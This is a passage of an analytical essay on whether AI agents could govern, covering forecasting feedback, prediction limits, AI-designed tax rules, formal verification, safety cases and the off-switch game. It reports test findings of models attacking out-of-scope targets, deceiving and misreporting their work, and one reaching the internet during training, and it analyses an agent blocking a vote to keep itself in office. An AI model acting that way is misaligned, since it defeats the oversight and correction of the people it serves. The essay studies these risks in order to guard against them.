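In other cases the forecasts never settle. If drivers avoid any road for which the agency forecasts a traffic jam, the forecast empties the road. The agency then forecasts a clear road, and the jam returns. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a single stable model if

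ε < c/β

ε measures how strongly the outcomes shift when the model changes, c measures how sharply the model's loss (its penalty for errors) curves around the minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. (Perdomo and colleagues write γ for c, but γ is the discount factor here.) The district forecasts settle because raising a forecast by one point moves the true chance by much less than a point. When ε reaches c/β, or when the loss lacks the required shape, retraining can go on forever.

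A stable model does not always have the smallest loss. In the district example, a forecast of an 83 per cent chance of growth has a lower expected squared error than the stable forecast of 75 per cent. The higher forecast is too optimistic, since it raises the true chance to only about 77 per cent, but it also makes growth easier to predict by bringing it closer to certainty. A governing agent rewarded for accurate forecasts would therefore have a reason to make society more predictable, whether or not this made people better off.

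*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss of all. That possibility matters more now that stability looks easier to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a learning method converges to stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, as it does for many common methods.

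Even a good stable model would not meet the conditions of Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorems. It is accurate about the society that its own forecasts helped to produce, but the theorems require accuracy for every action, including schedules the agent has never picked. If the agent wrongly believes that a wealth tax would ruin the country, it will never try one, so no new data will correct the belief. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a model has the same effect each time someone deploys it, but investors who have been misled once may react differently to the next forecast.

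### Events with few precedents

Suppose that 100 countries, observed for 50 years each, had five banking crises of a certain kind. That is a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent per country, but with only five cases, the true risk could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.23 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Estimating it as precisely as the near-optimal guarantee requires would take about 15 million country-years of data. The safety filter requires less precision. If its margin for model errors is 1, the estimate can be anywhere between about 0.07 and 0.135 per cent, but even confirming that it falls within this range would take about 38,000 country-years.

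These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if every country-year were an independent draw with the same risk. Banking crises spread across borders, so five crises may be one event. Banks have also changed so much in fifty years that the early records may be of little use for estimating the present risk.

A cautious agent could plan with the upper end of the range, 0.23 per cent, instead of looking for the exact figure. This is sensible for one known danger. But many conceivable disasters have no precedent, and an agent that took a pessimistic view of each would probably reject almost every decision, as the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues did when its cut-off was close to zero.

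### Predicting individual lives

Researchers have tested social prediction most thoroughly on individual families. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition based on a study of American families who had a child in a large city around 2000. Participants received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades, the child's "grit", the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. Participants trained their models on half of the families, whose outcomes they could see, and the organisers scored the models on other families,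 whose outcomes they had kept secret.

Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for every family. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than when predicting the average, and at 0.05, less than 3 per cent smaller. A simple model using four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the winners.

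The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so the poor results do not seem to be caused by any particular method. All the teams made their largest errors on unusual families. For example, they gave low probabilities of eviction to the families who were evicted. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, eviction affected only 6 per cent of the families in the training data, and R² values are hard to compare between outcomes that differ so much in frequency.

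To check whether the six outcomes were an unlucky choice, Cantrell and colleagues predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Household income was among the ten most predictable outcomes, with an R² of 0.53. These results come from half of the sample, and Cantrell and colleagues did not test the newest methods.

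Researchers disagree about why the scores are so low. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists three explanations: social scientists may misunderstand child development, the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable, or a few thousand families may be too few for machine learning. Better data can help in some cases. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, language models given people's essays predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. All of those people were born in Britain in 1958, so it is unclear whether the result holds for other groups.

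*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes by interviewing 40 of the families. The study's preprint, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), separates irreducible error, which no model could avoid with the same information, from learning error, which a better model or more data would remove. Only learning error counts against the guarantee, and it counts in full. If every family's true chance of eviction is 6 per cent and nothing in the data distinguishes one family from another, a model that gives each of them 6 per cent has an R² of zero, but its KL divergence is also zero, so it satisfies the theorems perfectly. A low R² alone is therefore not enough to tell which kind of error is responsible.

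A government also needs to predict what will happen to a particular family less than a caseworker does. The welfare formula is anonymous, so the agent has to predict how many families will be evicted but not which ones. If a million families each have an independent 6 per cent chance, the total will almost certainly be between 59,000 and 61,000. Individual luck averages out, but a recession that raised everyone's risk to 9 per cent would add 30,000 evictions. The Challenge tested forecasts rather than the effects of decisions, so it provides little evidence about such shocks or about how a new housing law would change the number of evictions.

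### Tax rules learned in a simulated economy

Two research teams have gone beyond forecasting and let an AI system set the rules for a group. In the first version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small simulated world in which four agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. The agents differ in skill, and each learns by trial and error to earn as much as it can for as little work as possible. A planner also learns by trial and error, and it sets the tax rates for seven income brackets in each of ten tax periods. All the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares.

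The planner was designed to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. Zheng and colleagues compared its tax schedule with no taxes, with the American federal rates of 2018 and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly people's earnings respond to taxation. The planner's schedule scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez formula, which came second. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. It still scored highest when the simulated taxpayers learned to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their taxes, much as the consultants in the earlier example did.

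Part of this lead may reflect the choice of measure, because the planner was trained on equality times productivity, while the Saez formula does not explicitly maximise it. The 2021 version of the work includes a fairer comparison, in a one-step economy that satisfies the formula's assumptions. There the two methods produced very similar tax schedules and welfare, which is good evidence that the learning method works. In one of the more complex worlds, the planner outperformed the Saez formula by 12 per cent on equality times productivity and by 8 per cent on a utilitarian measure of welfare.

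Zheng and colleagues also tried a learned schedule, without adjusting it, on people who played for money on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. It did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, so its 16 per cent lead in simulation did not carry over. It did better than the formula on a welfare measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes. This is a respectable result for a schedule learned only in simulation, but a government that had adopted it because of the simulation would have expected more. In the 2021 paper, Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to any real economy.

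### A redistribution rule that people voted for

Researchers at DeepMind based their simulation on human behaviour from the start. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One player always gets ten, and the other three each get an equal amount, between two and ten. Each player decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent before a rule divides it among the players.

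Each coin a player contributes becomes 1.6 coins. If the rule divides the fund equally, she gets back only 0.4 coins, so she loses 0.6 even though the group gains, and contributions decline over time. A "libertarian" rule returns all 1.6 coins to the player who contributed, which removes the incentive to hold back but doesn't correct for unequal starting amounts. A "liberal egalitarian" rule pays players according to the share of their own coins they contribute, so a poor player who gives everything receives as much as a rich player who does the same.

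Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. They then trained an AI system to design a rule that would win as many of these virtual players' votes as possible. New groups of people played under this rule and a rival one and voted on which to use in a final round, and the data from these games improved the virtual players for the next attempt. The final rule did well against every rival:

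| Rival rule | Share of human votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal division | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule designed for perfectly self-interested players | 57.2% |
| Human referees trained for the task | 63.3% |

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. As the simulation had predicted, the liberal egalitarian rule was the strongest of the traditional rivals. When inequality was at its highest, the AI's rule received 47.4 per cent of the votes in a contest between the two, which is not reliably different from a tie.

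The comparison with self-interested players tests the usual answer to Lucas. Koster and colleagues trained a second AI system in the same way, except that its virtual players maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. When players started out unequal, this system paid mostly the three poorer ones, who held most of the votes. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, and everyone, including the poorer players, ended up with less. When players started out equal, the two systems' rules were about equally popular. Rational agents were thus a good substitute for people only when starting points were equal, and taxation mainly deals with unequal ones.

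The rule carried over to humans so well partly because Koster and colleagues could repeat the experiment. They had about 4,000 sets of pilot data to train on, and a session took less than half an hour. A country cannot rerun a decade under a different tax code. The players also knew the vote was coming and had just experienced both rules, which is rarely true of voters in a general election. Koster and colleagues write that their results do not support an "AI government" in which autonomous agents make policy without human intervention. They see the method as a way to design proposals for elected representatives to decide on.

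### Populations made of language models

Language models could make simulated societies far more detailed than a game about coins or houses. A researcher asks the model to answer or act as a person of a certain age, income and political outlook, and repeats this for thousands of invented people. Aher and colleagues reported in 2023 that such simulations reproduced the results of several classic experiments, including one on obedience to authority. But when the simulated people estimated quantities, some models gave answers that were much more accurate than a human crowd's would be.

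More recent work studies groups of models rather than single answers. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025) found that language models playing a naming game with one another settle on shared conventions, as groups of people do. Critics replied that the models may only be repeating what they have read about such experiments, a problem known as data leakage. The objection is serious for government because a new policy has no published results for the models to repeat.

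*SocioVerse2* (2026) presents a framework for simulating populations over long periods and checks its simulations against opinion trends, census data, past procurement results and official statistics. The paper acknowledges that none of these checks fully covers hypothetical scenarios, which are the framework's main purpose. A user can run the same simulated society with and without a new tax, but the difference between the two runs shows only what the model's assumptions imply, so claims about real effects need outside evidence. The simulated people may also over-represent English-speaking and Western views, because the underlying language models learned from text with that bias.

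Some known errors would matter a great deal to the welfare formula. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee et al., 2024) found that a language model's answers to an American election survey came close to the real averages but varied too little from person to person. If Ana, Ben and Carla have satisfaction levels of 9, 9 and 1, their average is 6.3 and their geometric mean is 4.3. A simulation that put all three at 6.3 would get the average right but overstate the geometric mean by 2 points, and it would hide the low satisfaction of Carla, whom the geometric mean is meant to protect.

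Language models are also weak at predicting behaviour, which is mainly what a tax authority has to predict. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) cites a study of 156 scenario-based experiments in which language models replicated cultural differences in personality but not in behaviour.

No simulation of this kind appears to have a proven limit on its error for every state and every action, which the theorems require. Benchmarks that compare whole distributions are closer to the required form than those that compare averages, since the KL divergence also compares distributions. But a benchmark can include only situations in which people have already acted.

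Governments could measure some of the missing errors with trials. A tax authority might publish the model's forecast for a new tax schedule, introduce the schedule in twenty randomly chosen towns, and compare the results with the forecast. This would measure the model's error for one action under present conditions, which is much less than the theorems require but more than any simulation alone can offer. The method suits small decisions that come up often. Checking a fifty–fifty forecast to the filter's limit takes roughly 1,900 repetitions. A traffic light with a 90-second cycle completes that many in about two days, while an annual tax schedule would need about 1,900 years.

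## Showing that the deployed system is the one the proof describes

A government with a perfect world model would still have to show that the theorems apply to the system it installs. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's near-optimal guarantee covers their sparse-sampling procedure, which nobody can run at the required scale. The system a government could actually buy is a trained neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody wrote the network's decision rule, so nobody can compare it line by line with the rule in the proof.

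The safety filter narrows this gap because it works regardless of which network it filters. But the government would then need evidence that the filter's program has no errors and that the network can affect the country only through the filter.

### Proving something about a network

Formal verification uses mathematical deduction to show that a program has some property for every possible input. Suppose a tiny network sets the top tax rate from two inputs, unemployment u and public debt d, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The rate in per cent is

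30 + 10 × [max(0, 2u − d) + max(0, d − u)]

The legislature wants to be sure the rate never exceeds 55 per cent. Testers could try a million combinations and still miss a bad one. A verifier works with ranges instead. The first term in the brackets lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the rate lies between 30 and 60. This proves a ceiling of 60 but not of 55, although the network's true maximum is 50. If the verifier splits the range of debt at 0.5 and bounds each half separately, the ceiling falls to 55 in both, and the proof succeeds.

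A method like this sometimes fails to prove a true statement, but it never proves a false one. Its weakness is the amount of computation it can require. With a hundred inputs, splitting each range once gives about 10³⁰ cases. The proof also covers only the tax rate, but the public cares about how the rate affects people.

### Specification, world model and verifier

A proof about outcomes requires a description of the world as well as of the network. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components. They rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety that version would provide.

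| Component | What it supplies | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Which effects are acceptable | A panel of judges relies on its intuitions | Experts write out comprehensive safety properties in formal language |
| World model | What each output would lead to | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model with a proof that it simplifies the laws of physics correctly |
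| Verifier | Whether the system meets the specification in that model | Ad hoc tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not. Either kind depends on the accuracy of the world model, so confidence in it falls with each additional year in which the model could be wrong.

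For an agent that sets taxes, the specification could be a floor on the country's expected welfare. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing afterwards. A floor meets this condition, unlike an instruction to raise measured welfare as far as possible.

The world model is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that engineers could model a system's sensors with great rigour, but rule this out for social phenomena. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and having it check them all.

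Suppose raising the tax rate from 40 to 50 per cent must not cut the revenue from top earners by more than 5 per cent. If their reported income could fall by up to 20 per cent, the rise meets the requirement, because revenue would at worst stay the same (50 × 0.8 = 40). If their income could fall by up to 30 per cent, the rise does not meet it, because revenue could drop by 12.5 per cent. Someone has to choose the range, and a range wide enough to be safe may block most decisions.

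Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one, which makes the verifier's task easier. Suppose the agent's rule shrinks the gap between public debt and a target of 60 per cent of national income by a fifth each year, and unforeseen events add at most 2 percentage points a year. If the gap is at most 10 points this year, it is at most 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10 points next year, and the same holds for every later year. This one calculation covers every sequence of such events. Researchers call the object that such an argument relies on a certificate. A neural network can search for certificates while a small, trusted program checks them.

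A war that added 15 points in one year would break the assumption, and the certificate would guarantee nothing. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that detect when an assumption fails and hand control to a simpler backup system, but a country would need people to take over.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a good model includes its own uncertainty, so limited knowledge leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This holds only if the modellers know how uncertain they should be, which is difficult when modelling a whole society. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. But that system could do great harm with a good model of computer networks and a poor one of the economy, whereas governing requires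 a good model of the economy. Finally, they say that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but where nobody can make the assumptions good enough, that is a reason to delegate less authority to AI systems.

### How far proofs reach into the world

The best-known criticism of this programme is that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that software bugs would not make the lander fail. They proved nothing about the landing or about hardware faults such as a defective transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per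 cent of the risk to programming and software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

Dickson's other objections concern the size of the models and the data they need. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell made of two billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson concludes that strong guarantees will not be available in the near term for most of the threats that worry people, because those threats involve human bodies and minds.

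A reader commenting on Dickson's post argues that he attacks a broader proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Their paper gives narrow examples, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, none of which requires simulating a human body. The reply is partly fair, but Dickson also quotes a more ambitious passage about limiting the risk of harmful uses of any sequence. He overstates his case when he writes that advocates mostly expect failure rates of zero, because the definition of guaranteed safety allows any sound limit on the probability of failure.

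The difference between narrow and broad claims also matters in government. An agency could prove that its software never pays a pension below the legal minimum, because both amounts are numbers in the program, but it could not prove in the same way that a pension reform leaves old people better off. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's guarantee is about how people fare, so Dickson's objections apply to it in full.

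Advocates can point to one way to ensure that a proof applies to the installed program. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. Researchers used an automated method to extract its algorithm as Python code, then proved in the verification language Dafny that it adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. A user could install the code instead of the network. The speaker calls this a toy example, and it depends on everyone agreeing on what correct addition is. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace safety work on generally capable AI, partly because giving up such AI would be uncompetitive.

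### What ARIA's programme has changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the approach with £59m. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. According to Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme aimed to provide the kind of quantitative guarantee people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. An AI system that governs would need a very similar guarantee.

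ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled a funding round for specialised machine learning because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned second phase of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the phase was meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, but that hypothesis proved false.

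Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she moves the £18m originally meant for machine learning into tools for modelling and proof, and judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and ends in late 2027. ARIA is giving £22m to eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

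This narrower goal looks achievable. In an earlier American programme, verified components, including an operating-system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The work of writing proofs has grown too fast as systems get larger, but AI may change that. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a team that used general-purpose AI to help translate zlib, a compression library found in virtually every computer, into the proof language Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

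Verified software could protect a governing system's filter and the channel through which citizens send their ratings, but it would not show that the system's decisions are good for society. Ammann lists macroeconomic modelling among the possible later applications, but there the aim is to make models easier to audit, not to certify a system that acts by itself. She adds that verification in such fields may have to test for consistency instead of correctness, though a consistent model of the economy can still be wrong.

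Ammann also notes that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the deployed system. A government could compare a digital fingerprint of the installed program with that of the verified one, and the fingerprints would differ if even one number in the program had changed. The comparison would show which program is on the disk, but not whether the hardware runs it faithfully. Each vendor update would also create a new program that needs its own proof.

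### What undecidability rules out

Some critics argue that the whole effort is mathematically hopeless. A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some procedure always reaches the correct answer in a finite number of steps. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, which makes that problem undecidable.

Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. This also rules out a perfect safety checker. Given any harmless program P, one can write a new program that runs P and, if P finishes, sets every tax rate to 100 per cent. The new program is dangerous exactly when P finishes. A checker that could recognise every dangerous program could therefore tell whether P finishes, which is impossible in general. Rice's theorem extends this limit to every property of a program's behaviour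 that some programs have and others lack.

In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this kind of argument to show that no procedure could contain every possible superintelligent program, because the procedure would have to decide whether running a given program would harm people. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of alignment.

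These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but a computer can still prove things about particular ones. It can easily establish, for example, that a program that counts to ten will stop. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) therefore goes too far when it infers from Turing's result that computers are inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before running them. A government also doesn't need a verdict on every program. Its verifier could reject anything it fails to prove safe, which would turn away some safe programs but never accept a dangerous one by mistake.

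Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building alignment into a system's architecture instead of testing for it afterwards. Designers can start with a finite set of operations proven to be aligned and build from them a family of systems that are also aligned. They also want every system to halt after finitely many steps. The construction is useful only if combining operations preserves the property that people care about, and it may not, just as a state that can afford either of two tax cuts may go bankrupt if it enacts both.

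A computer could in principle check a single network of fixed size on every input, because the network can receive only finitely many inputs and produces each output in a fixed number of steps. The obstacle for such a network is therefore the number of inputs rather than undecidability, since a text of 100 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. Undecidability becomes relevant again if the system can write and run programs of any length.

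In 2025, Aran Nayebi found another obstacle when he studied how much people and AI agents must communicate to reach approximate agreement, with high probability, on a number of tasks or objectives. With enough agents or objectives, the amount of communication needed becomes prohibitive in some cases, no matter how rational the agents are or how much computing power they have. Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode all human values and that people must agree on a smaller set of priorities. This counts heavily against trying to specify everything ten million citizens want. Agreeing on a few limits that nearly everyone accepts, such as a ban on defaulting on pensions, would take much less communication.

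### What tests found in 2026

No frontier AI model comes with a proof that it will behave well in the world, so the evidence about deployed systems comes from testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its precautions within a day.

Tests also lose much of their value if a system can recognise them. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 tests it is given. If the tests resemble real use, its failure rate is below 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the model recognised 900 of the tests and behaved differently in them, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3 per cent. If it recognised all of them, the results are no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

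The UK's AI Security Institute faced this difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. The tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the institute cautioned that the model's awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour.

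A model that recognises a simulation might disregard its instructions more often because nothing there is real, or less often because testers are watching, so the 29.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often it would do so in ordinary use. The institute still counted the actions as failures to follow instructions, which seems right because a governing system would have to respect legal limits even where breaking them looked harmless.

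In late September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would continue a task without asking permission and use external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work.

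The decision is evidence that testing can work, since OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up a planned product. It also shows that a good record is weak evidence about the next version. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the change as a regression whose cause OpenAI still had to investigate. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain said it was hard to balance this persistence with staying within its permitted scope. A government would face the same trade-off with a system that treats a court order as an obstacle to increasing welfare.

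The theorems assume that the agent can only choose from its list of delegated actions. An agent with access to software tools can take actions that are not on the list. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model reached a public chatbot during training, although it was supposed to have no internet access. A filter that checks only tax schedules would not have detected this. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

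### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides that claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues favour a "positive safety case", in which developers must provide evidence that a system is safe, not just report that testers found nothing wrong.

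Some safety cases rest on the claim that a system is incapable of doing the harm in question. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of frontier safety cases, cites a template that uses such an "inability argument" for cyberattacks. This option is not open to a governing system, because anything with the power to set a country's taxes has the power to ruin it. The argument would have to rely on the system's behaviour and on the safeguards around it. For the tax-setting agent, it might look like this:

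| Claim | Possible evidence | Can anyone prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's program does what the theorem requires | Formal verification of the code | Yes |
| The installed program is the verified one | Digital fingerprints and hardware audits | Partly |
| The network can act only through the filter | Verified software and simulated attacks | Partly |
| The world model's error is within the limit | Trials in randomly chosen towns | No |
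| Citizens' ratings reflect how they actually fare | Surveys and independent audits | No |

A proof guarantees its conclusion if its assumptions are true, but the evidence in a safety case only makes the conclusion more likely, and the doubts about each claim add up. If each of these five claims has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25 per cent. The list may also leave out a danger that nobody thought of.

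Evidence can also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a test driver intervening. That record may become a poor guide to the car's safety if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

Redundant safeguards can make a safety case stronger if they fail independently. Two independent filters that each miss one ruinous decision in 100 will together miss one in 10,000. But if the filters share a world model, and the same errors in that model cause half of each filter's misses, together they will miss at least one in 200. A second filter from another supplier would add little if both suppliers trained their models on the same national statistics.

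Engineers have made many things very safe without proving them safe. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Those engineers could learn from thousands of bridges, and one collapse did not bring down the others. A government that installs one system for a whole country has no such sample, so its safety case would have to rely more on small trials and on being able to remove the system in time.

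## Keeping the power to take authority back

A government can remove a failing system in time only if someone still has the power to do it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorems do not cover that power. The proofs hold people's preferences and the welfare formula fixed, and they do not model a public that changes its mind and dismisses the agent.

An agent that maximises welfare may even have a reason to prevent its dismissal. Suppose γ is 0.95, and the agent predicts yearly welfare of 0.7 if it stays in office and 0.6 if voters replace it with a parliament. The discounted totals are 14 and 12. Suppose also that an imminent vote would certainly remove the agent, and that one tax schedule would leave too little money to hold the vote. The agent picks that schedule as long as doing so lowers discounted welfare by less than 2. Citizens who value being able to dismiss their ruler could rate such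 a future low, but this helps only if they notice the loss and mind it enough.

The agent's prediction may also be wrong. If parliament would achieve 0.8, the agent has blocked an improvement, and nobody will find out. The agent's authority must be revocable even when its model is badly mistaken, so a proof that assumes the model is nearly right cannot guarantee revocability. The safety filter's refusal to act cannot replace revocability either, because the refusal depends on the same model and not on a decision by the public.

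### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have its own reason to let people stop it. In the game, a robot can act at once, announce an action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching it off is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what the action is worth to her.

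Suppose a governing agent is considering a tax reform that is worth either +10 or −10 to the citizens, and it is 60 per cent confident that the reform is good. Imposing the reform has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent waits for the citizens to decide, and they always judge correctly, they allow a good reform and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Leaving the citizens able to stop the reform therefore raises the expected value by 4.

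The gain shrinks as the agent becomes more confident, and it can become a loss if the citizens sometimes make the wrong choice:

| Agent's confidence that the reform is good | Value of acting at once | Gain from waiting if citizens never err | Gain from waiting if citizens err 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | −1 |

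In this example, an agent that leans towards the reform has a reason to wait only while its confidence is lower than the citizens' chance of judging correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that waiting for a perfectly rational person's decision never leaves a robot worse off, but that a robot that is certain what the person wants will defer only if the person is perfectly rational. For example, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. In their model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which would favour waiting on major decisions.

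The main objection is that the agent loses its reason to defer as it learns. A governing agent that collected citizens' ratings every year could quickly become more than 90 per cent confident. This is dangerous mainly when the confidence is unjustified, because an agent that is 99 per cent sure of a harmful reform overrides the citizens in exactly the case for which they kept the switch. Designers cannot solve this by adding doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from, as a general government would.

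The game also fits government poorly in two respects. First, it assumes that the person knows what the action is worth to her and the robot does not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets out this assumption formally. Citizens often don't know what a tax reform will do to them, and the agent may have the better forecast. Second, the switch is the robot's only source of information about the person's wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, collect the information and then decide for itself. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's scheme provides such a source, because the agent can learn what citizens want from their ratings.

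Other work on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, does not rely on doubt. Soares and colleagues (2015) tried to change an agent's utility function so that it would not mind being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. That indifference is a fragile basis for a constitution, because a small advantage either way would decide what the agent does. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) showed that some learning methods can still find the best decision rule if people do not interrupt them too often. The interruptions then do not distort what the agent learns, but an agent that has learned the best rule for a fixed objective may still have a reason to avoid being interrupted again.

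A more recent approach is to make obeying a lawful order a duty that the agent does not weigh against welfare. In tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes kept attacking simulated targets after an explicit instruction about its limits, which suggests that developers cannot yet rely on training to instill this duty.

### Losing control without a revolt

An agent might accept dismissal at any time and still be impossible to dismiss in practice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society through many separate decisions to use AI, without any system trying to seize power. It says people influence the state by voting and protesting, but also because the state needs their work, taxes and cooperation. The paper argues that this need may matter more than votes and protests, and that people underestimate it because no state has ever been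 without it.

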